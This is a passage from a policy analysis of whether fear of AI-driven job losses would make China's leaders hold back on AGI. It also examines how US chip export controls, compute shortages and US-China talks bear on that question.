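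S may be smaller than these statements imply. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. A country planning a first strike could not test it realistically, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. China has nuclear weapons, so on this view it could fall behind in AGI without being open to conquest. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. They might also worry about losing influence or markets, which nuclear weapons do little to prevent.

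AI could also reduce U, because it helps the police. Chinese companies have led the world in facial recognition, and the government was already using AI widely for surveillance before 2020. More capable systems could read far more messages and reports than human censors can, and might spot a planned protest before anyone gathered. AGI could therefore make people angrier while making it harder for them to organise. But the Party also sees risks, and Chen Yixin has warned that misusing AI could threaten political security and ideological stability, according to Vesti, a Bulgarian news site. Singer and Sheehan think officials may have become less worried about chatbots, because a chatbot that makes a forbidden remark to one user does less harm than a post that millions of people share.

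### Four options and two beliefs

The condition covers only two options, restraint and deployment at full speed. China's leaders have at least four, and the best one depends partly on whether they think the United States is racing to build AGI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that full-speed deployment brings a 20% chance of unrest that would do 50 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10. Slowing AGI development avoids all of it but does 4 units of harm through lost growth. Slowing down alone also weakens China's security, which adds 8 units if the United States is racing and 3 if it isn't. Building AGI and withholding it from most employers avoids only 7 of the 10 units, because some companies will use it anyway. Lost growth does only 3 units of harm in this case, because the government can still use AGI in laboratories and in jobs that are hard to fill, and withholding it doesn't weaken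 security.

| Option | Net benefit if the US is racing | Net benefit if the US is holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Build and deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Build and withhold | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Slow down alone | 10 − 4 − 8 = −2 | 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 |
| Seek an agreement | No reliable agreement is available | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |

In this example, withholding AGI beats slowing down alone under both beliefs. It gives China most of the protection from unrest and leaves it with the technology if a crisis comes. It would therefore appeal to leaders who were unsure what the Americans were doing.

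The result depends most on whether leaders trust themselves to keep a finished AGI out of the economy. If companies and local governments found ways to use it, so that withholding it prevented only 2 units of unrest instead of 7, the net benefit would be −1. Slowing down would then be better if the United States was holding back, but not if it was racing. Defenders of the disruption argument should probably try to show that China can't build AGI without also deploying it.

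Slowing down also looks better in the example than it would in practice, because it mostly postpones job losses. A delay is still useful if the government spends the time on unemployment insurance or training, but otherwise the same unrest arrives a few years later.

### Does Beijing think America is racing?

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and the Treasury secretary stressed the importance of staying ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who treat opposition to a moratorium and Amodei's call for a slowdown as two versions of the same effort to contain China. Amodei and Altman have since said that their companies did slow down, and Altman said this had hurt OpenAI competitively, according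 to The Free Press Journal. A Chinese official could reasonably ask how Beijing would verify that the companies had slowed down.

American politicians have their own reasons for believing they are in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Each government can cite the other's statements as proof that it has to hurry.

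Chinese views of a slowdown are more varied than the official reaction suggests. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that state media mostly attacked how Amodei had talked about China and said relatively little about pacing itself. Many people in China's technology and policy circles doubted his motives or thought the plan unworkable. Some influential people in the policy community privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as a response. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, told the *Guardian* that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume.

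Gao Wen holds the more common view. He said in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, presumably including worries about jobs.

Compliance with an agreement would be hard to verify. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see each side's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that requires military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI. This could make the military competition less dangerous, but civilian AI could still replace workers.

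The United States and China have a new dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for reporting incidents, though the current status of both is unclear. Both are about safety, but if they ever led to a joint limit on frontier development, they would also give Chinese jobs some protection, without Beijing having to admit that it feared its own unemployed.

### Could the state share the gains instead?

Some people argue that China has less to fear from AGI than democracies do, because a state with so much power over capital could redistribute the gains more easily. The government owns the largest banks and many of the largest companies. During the crackdown, state bodies also took board seats at some private technology companies, and Xi's Common Prosperity campaign partly targeted the concentration of wealth in that sector. If a few AI companies earned enormous profits, their owners could do much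 less than American owners could to stop the government from taking a share.

China's government could probably afford to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. If AI displaced 14.5 million people, 2% of the workforce, and the government paid each of them half the average office wage, or about 46,600 yuan a year, the annual cost would be 676 billion yuan, roughly 0.5% of national output. If the same number lost their jobs every year for five years and none found new work, the annual cost would reach about 3.4 trillion yuan, or 2.4% of output. If AGI raised growth by even one percentage point a year, the extra output would more than cover these payments.

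Power over capital helps displaced workers only if leaders want to use it for them. Xi objects to generous cash support, and Sheehan found that the measures the *People's Daily* had described as a safety net were mostly about education, and none involved redistributing money. After collecting the profits, the government would also have to get the money to drivers and freelancers who have never paid into unemployment insurance, through local governments that are short of cash.

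AGI might make China's leaders less afraid of unemployed people than they are now. Workers have some power over any government because it needs them to produce things and pay taxes. If AGI did most of the work, a strike would do little damage, and the government would have less reason to share what the machines produced. That would be bad for the unemployed and would weaken the case that fear of job losses would make China hold back.

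If redistribution works, workers displaced by AGI would still have an income. Leaders would then have less reason to fear unrest, so the disruption argument would fail.

### Cases in which Beijing faced a similar choice

The government accepted the 25 million layoffs at state-owned companies around the turn of the century, and the protests that came with them, because leaders thought unprofitable companies were holding the economy back. This is good evidence that the Party will put up with mass disruption when it expects growth in return.

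The case applies only partly to AGI. Private companies and exporters were about to hire huge numbers of people, and machines could not have done those jobs. AGI would compete with people for new jobs as well as old ones. A reader of Sheehan's article points out that the government also expanded university places quickly in 1999, which kept young people out of the job market for a few years. The government could hardly do the same today, when graduates are the people who can't find work.

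Private tutoring is the best-known case on the other side. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects to relieve the pressure on pupils and the cost to parents. The ban destroyed much of an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. So Chinese leaders are willing to sacrifice a successful industry for social reasons, whatever investors think.

But tutoring had no military value, and no rival country gained anything when China gave it up. The economy also grew by 8.4% that year, so it could absorb the loss. Protecting jobs can't have been the leaders' main concern, because the ban put many young graduates out of work. If they made a similar decision about AI, they would be more likely to ban a particular use, such as replacing teachers, than to stop companies from developing better models.

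The internet may be a closer parallel. In 2024 Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she "would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of fear for Party rule (reproduced in Newsio, 2024). She pointed out that people had wrongly predicted the same restraint with the internet. Beijing built one of the world's largest internet industries and censored what people could do with it, which is much the same as building AGI and controlling its use.

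Controlling how employers use AGI would probably be harder than blocking websites, though. A censor can block a foreign news site for the whole country at once, and few officials lose anything as a result. An employer who replaces ten clerks with software saves money and helps local officials meet their AI adoption targets, and the change may not be visible from outside.

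## How chip controls could change the domestic pressures on Beijing

Beijing's fear of job losses seems more likely to limit how employers use AI than how capable developers make it. American chip controls could change that fear, or what leaders do about it, in at least four ways. They could slow the spread of AI, make AI a matter of national security, give people a foreign government to blame for hard times, and give Washington something to offer in negotiations. Researchers have measured a few of these causal links, and companies and journalists have reported others, but several are conjecture.

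### Rationed chatbots and rising prices

In mid-November 2026, users of DeepSeek's free app and website began hitting limits. According to Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026), some reached their daily quota in under two hours, and many could no longer continue long conversations that had been idle for a week. DeepSeek's messages to users mentioned "insufficient computing power". Weekly use of its V4.1 Flash model had nearly quadrupled in two months on OpenRouter, a service developers use to call many companies' models. DeepSeek had also had at least five outages or other faults since the start of October, one lasting five hours.

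These limits appeared the weekend before BIS released the new American rental rule, so the rule didn't cause them. American developers are short of compute too. World Journal's *中國算力不足 DeepSeek功能降級* points out that Amodei calls compute Anthropic's deepest commercial problem.

The price gap between China and the rest of the world is a better sign of the controls' effect, since a worldwide shortage would raise prices in both. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300s costs about $600,000 internationally but recently sold for $2.8 million in China. It puts China's 2026 supply of AI chips at up to 3.5 million and demand at far more than 5 million.

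Users are paying more as well. Several Chinese cloud companies raised compute prices in 2026, some by more than 30%, according to an *Economic Daily* article on 凤凰网. The average price of using a Chinese AI model nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026, according to a state research institute cited in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). But daily use also rose, to about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times the previous December's level.

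Prices and use both rose, so demand must have grown faster than supply. A fall in supply alone would have raised prices but reduced use. AI is spreading quickly in China despite the shortage. It might have spread faster with more chips, but nobody has measured by how much. Some chips are also idle while users wait. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes a data-centre executive who says this happens because the available chips are often the wrong model or in the wrong region.

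### Why the shortage may not protect jobs

DeepSeek rationed access for free users and had separate rules for developers who pay per token. An employer replacing clerks with software would normally be a paying customer, so this kind of rationing mostly does not affect the companies that might cut jobs.

Higher prices probably won't stop them either. Suppose replacing an office worker takes 20 million tokens a day, which is a guess. At the 42 cents per million that DeepSeek charged for output in February, that would cost about $2,100 over 250 working days. If the price doubled, the cost would be $4,200, still less than a third of the average office wage of $13,700. (The employer would also have to pay someone to set up and check the system.)

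The total amount of compute doesn't look like much of a barrier. Replacing 14.5 million workers, the 2% loss considered earlier, would take

14.5 million × 20 million = 290 trillion tokens a day

That is a lot, but China's daily token use grew by about 370 trillion in the first half of 2026. If each worker took only 2 million tokens a day, the total would be 29 trillion, or 6% of China's daily use in June. These figures treat all tokens alike, although a large model needs far more compute per token than a small one. A shortage would protect more jobs if only the largest models could do the work.

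Much of the work seems to need less than that. Tencent said in November that the rental rule would probably slow the training of its next model but would not substantially hurt its cloud business, which mainly runs inference. Its chief strategy officer said its more efficient models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Zhipu already serves all the online traffic of its GLM-5.3-Flash model on Chinese chips, 凤凰网 reports. Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max uses nearly half as many tokens per attempt on tests of AI agents and costs 58% less per task, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. So the same chips can serve more customers.

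The founder of an education technology company, quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, says the restrictions have barely affected companies that build AI into their products. Few of them train their own models, and those that do don't need the best chips. All of these companies have reasons to reassure investors or customers, but their accounts agree.

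The controls might even speed up the use of AI in offices. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that several developers have turned to application suites for growth while progress on their models slows. A company can sell a better accounting assistant without building a much better model. Caixin also reported in November that Tencent's WorkBuddy had passed 10 million daily users and the office version of ByteDance's Doubao 8 million.

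China could therefore suffer much of the disruption from AI without getting a frontier model. This may be the worst outcome of the controls for Beijing, since it would have to deal with unemployed accountants while still being behind the United States in AI.

The controls could slow the spread of AI more if developers moved chips from serving customers to training. Tencent did something similar in 2025, when it prioritised its own AI work over renting chips to cloud customers. The rental rule may force more such choices, because a developer that loses its rented chips overseas has to train in China, on chips that might otherwise be used to serve customers. IFP estimated in October that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

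On balance, the controls probably slow job losses a little. The shortages are well documented, but their effect on employment is conjecture.

### Self-reliance before and after October 2022

Hao Chen, a Harvard political economist, argues in a Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia interview that the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China. In his account, Chinese companies concluded that they had either lost or must build everything themselves. If national leaders concluded the same, restraint on AI would look much less attractive to them, because slowing down would mean giving in to foreign pressure.

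But China wanted to lead in AI and rely less on foreign technology well before the controls, so a fair assessment of their effects should focus on what changed after October 2022. The table draws mainly on Singer and Sheehan and on Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*.

| | Before October 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for AI | Lead the world by 2030 (2017 plan) | Spread AI through nearly every industry (2025 plan) |
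| Self-reliance | National chip fund from 2014; "Dual Circulation" strategy from about 2020 | Politburo call to concentrate resources on chips and basic software (2025) |
| Treatment of AI companies | Crackdown from 2020 | Looser rules from 2023 |
| Money | 48% of world funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | 932 billion yuan of AI capital spending expected in 2026 |

Only Beijing's treatment of AI companies clearly changed direction soon after the controls. Singer and Sheehan say the controls looked like a major, perhaps existential, threat to Chinese AI in late 2022, although their effect turned out to be modest. But ChatGPT's release, the economic slump and the lockdown protests came at about the same time as the controls, and there is no good way to tell which of these led Beijing to go easier on AI companies.

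The spending figures are even harder to attribute to the controls. Rhodium expects China's AI capital spending to roughly double in 2026, more than three years after the first rule. American companies, which face no such controls at home, are expected to invest about $800 billion in data centres the same year. Much of China's increase must therefore come from the worldwide boom. The controls have also reduced some spending, including Tencent's in 2025.

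The controls have most plausibly affected the chip industry. Chen says domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese AI chip market rose from under 10% to nearly 50% in three years, though Beijing's own limits on imports contributed. (He also says DeepSeek V4 was not trained on Nvidia hardware, but traces of Blackwell chips in the model contradict this.) After the rental rule, Tencent's president predicted it would speed up Chinese chip development, and a Shanghai investor called the restrictions "a huge boost" to domestic replacements.

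This is a race to make chips, and a government could want secure supplies of them for its hospitals, factories and army without caring much about AGI. Rhodium expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips rather than on frontier developers. Still, more Chinese chips would make it easier to pursue AGI later.

American arguments for the controls may push Beijing towards an AGI race more directly. In September an article on 凤凰网 told Chinese readers that Amodei's case for chip controls had raised the question of whether China could still get the compute for the next leap in AI. The Cairo Review essay argues that officials in Beijing know many Americans expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive advantage. A Chinese official who shares that expectation would conclude that holding back is dangerous.

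There is an effect in the opposite direction. The pressure to race depends roughly on

chance that more effort would change the outcome × what is at stake

Controls raise the apparent stakes of the AI race but, by leaving China short of chips, lower its chance of winning however hard it tries. If they cut that chance from 40% to 30%, the stakes would have to rise by a third to leave the pressure to race unchanged. Leaders who thought the race hopeless would still seem more likely to keep going than to seek an agreement, since they could always hope that Chinese chips would improve.

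Companies have reported the push towards self-reliance, and market share figures support their reports. It is plausible that the controls have made China's leaders keener on AGI, but this is conjecture.

### Slower growth and someone to blame

If the controls slow China's economy, they could raise unemployment even if AI replaced no workers. The direct effect is probably small. Rhodium's 932 billion yuan is about 0.7% of national output. If companies would have spent another 300 billion with unrestricted access to chips, the difference would be about 0.2% of output, and much of that money would have gone to foreign suppliers. The controls could do more harm by slowing productivity growth, but there seems to be no good estimate of how much.

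Slower growth might make leaders more careful about layoffs, or more eager for AI to revive the economy, as they were in 2023. The economy also affects how much China can spend on AI. Rhodium notes that the largest companies fund their AI work through shopping and advertising businesses, which depend on household spending. If AI puts many people out of work and they spend less, companies such as Alibaba will have less money to develop their next models.

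The controls might make unrest less dangerous to the Party by giving people a foreign government to blame. A graduate who blames Washington for the lack of jobs is less likely to protest against Beijing. The Chinese government already criticises the controls in public. If that criticism persuaded people, leaders would have less to fear from unemployment and less reason to hold back on AI.

There appears to be no published survey or study showing that unemployed people in China blame the chip controls. The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek's rationing, and it suggests that users blame the company instead. City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill* describes how users who had built romantic companions on the chatbot attacked the company when their old conversations froze. One wrote "Give me back my husband" five times. DeepSeek's rating in Xiaomi's app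 store fell to 2.6 out of 5. On Weibo, users urged DeepSeek's founder to start charging and asked how the company could compete with American models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*.

Chatbot users who posted app store reviews complained mostly about the company. But their reactions are a poor guide to how a laid-off accountant would react, and people who post reviews are not a random sample.

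It also makes little sense to blame the controls for jobs lost to AI, because the controls slow AI down. Officials could more plausibly blame them when a start-up closes because it can't afford chips, but such closures would affect far fewer people. Officials may also not want to draw attention to the damage. The Shanghai investor Bob Chen's post "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour" circulated widely before someone took it down. It isn't known who removed it or why, but a government that wanted to use the controls as an excuse would have had some reason to leave it up.

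### Chips in the talks with Washington

Washington could in principle offer chips in return for restraint on AI. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed to in September. The two sides would exchange views on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Bessent did not list chips or jobs among the topics.

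The two governments didn't publicly connect them at the summit nine days later either. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That condition depends on American progress, so China could meet it by waiting and would gain nothing by slowing its own AI.

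Both governments bargain over chips, but with things other than limits on AI. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and when reporters asked him about divisions in his administration, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". The Commerce Department released the rental rule the same day. China's main leverage is its exports of rare earths and other minerals. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Beijing needs to stop the spiral of export controls, and advises it to negotiate and hold off on new mineral controls. She doesn't suggest offering limits on AI.

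Bessent described the plans for the AI dialogue and has complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. He could therefore raise chips and AI restraint together, but nothing published shows that he has.

Trading chips for restraint would be awkward in any case, because Beijing could resume a training run in a day but Washington couldn't take back American chips already in China. Washington could reduce this problem by renting the chips or licensing them in small batches. It would also have to convince Beijing that the next administration or Congress would honour the deal, which has become harder since the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections.

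American officials would probably be most willing to offer chips that are good for inference and poor for training. Those chips help employers spread AI through the economy, so supplying them could increase the job losses that Beijing fears.

The two governments could instead try to agree on jobs. Chen says that job losses from AI are politically sensitive for every government and that the United States hasn't had a serious public conversation about them either. But each government can slow the use of AI in its own offices without the other's permission. The main reason to coordinate is that a country that protects its clerks may lose business to one that doesn't. Jobs could also divide the two governments if China makes up for weaker demand at home by exporting more.

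The United States and China could make a modest agreement to share data on which jobs AI is replacing and which kinds of retraining work. Neither side would have to reveal military secrets or trust the other much, but the agreement would also do little to slow AGI. Both this deal and one that trades chips for AI restraint are conjecture for now.

### Do the controls add to Beijing's caution?

If fear of job losses already makes China's leaders hold back from AGI, chip controls would limit what Chinese developers can build but also make leaders less willing to hold back, because restraint would carry a greater security risk. The controls would also weaken that fear if they slowed job losses. Washington would then be replacing some of Beijing's own caution with a limit on chip supply that smuggling and Chinese-made chips gradually weaken. On this reading, the United States should say what China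 could gain by slowing down, since controls that stay in place whatever Beijing does give it no reason to slow down.

The evidence better fits another reading, in which the fear limits how employers use AI but not what developers build. If so, the controls have little restraint on AGI to undercut. A shortage of inference chips would add to Beijing's limits on adoption only where officials weren't already holding employers back. If the United States wants to slow frontier models, it makes more sense to focus on large training clusters and chipmaking machines than on the chips that run ordinary chatbots. These targets overlap, however, because developers also use inference chips in post-training, when a model generates huge numbers of answers to learn from.

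Selling China plenty of inference chips so that job losses arrive sooner and frighten its leaders would be unwise and cruel. Beijing could restrict layoffs and keep the chips, and Chinese developers would have more revenue to spend on training.

If fear of job losses doesn't restrain Beijing at all, the controls can't make it more or less cautious by raising or easing that fear. Policymakers could then leave Chinese unemployment out of the decision and weigh how much the controls slow Chinese models against the lost sales and the help they give Huawei.
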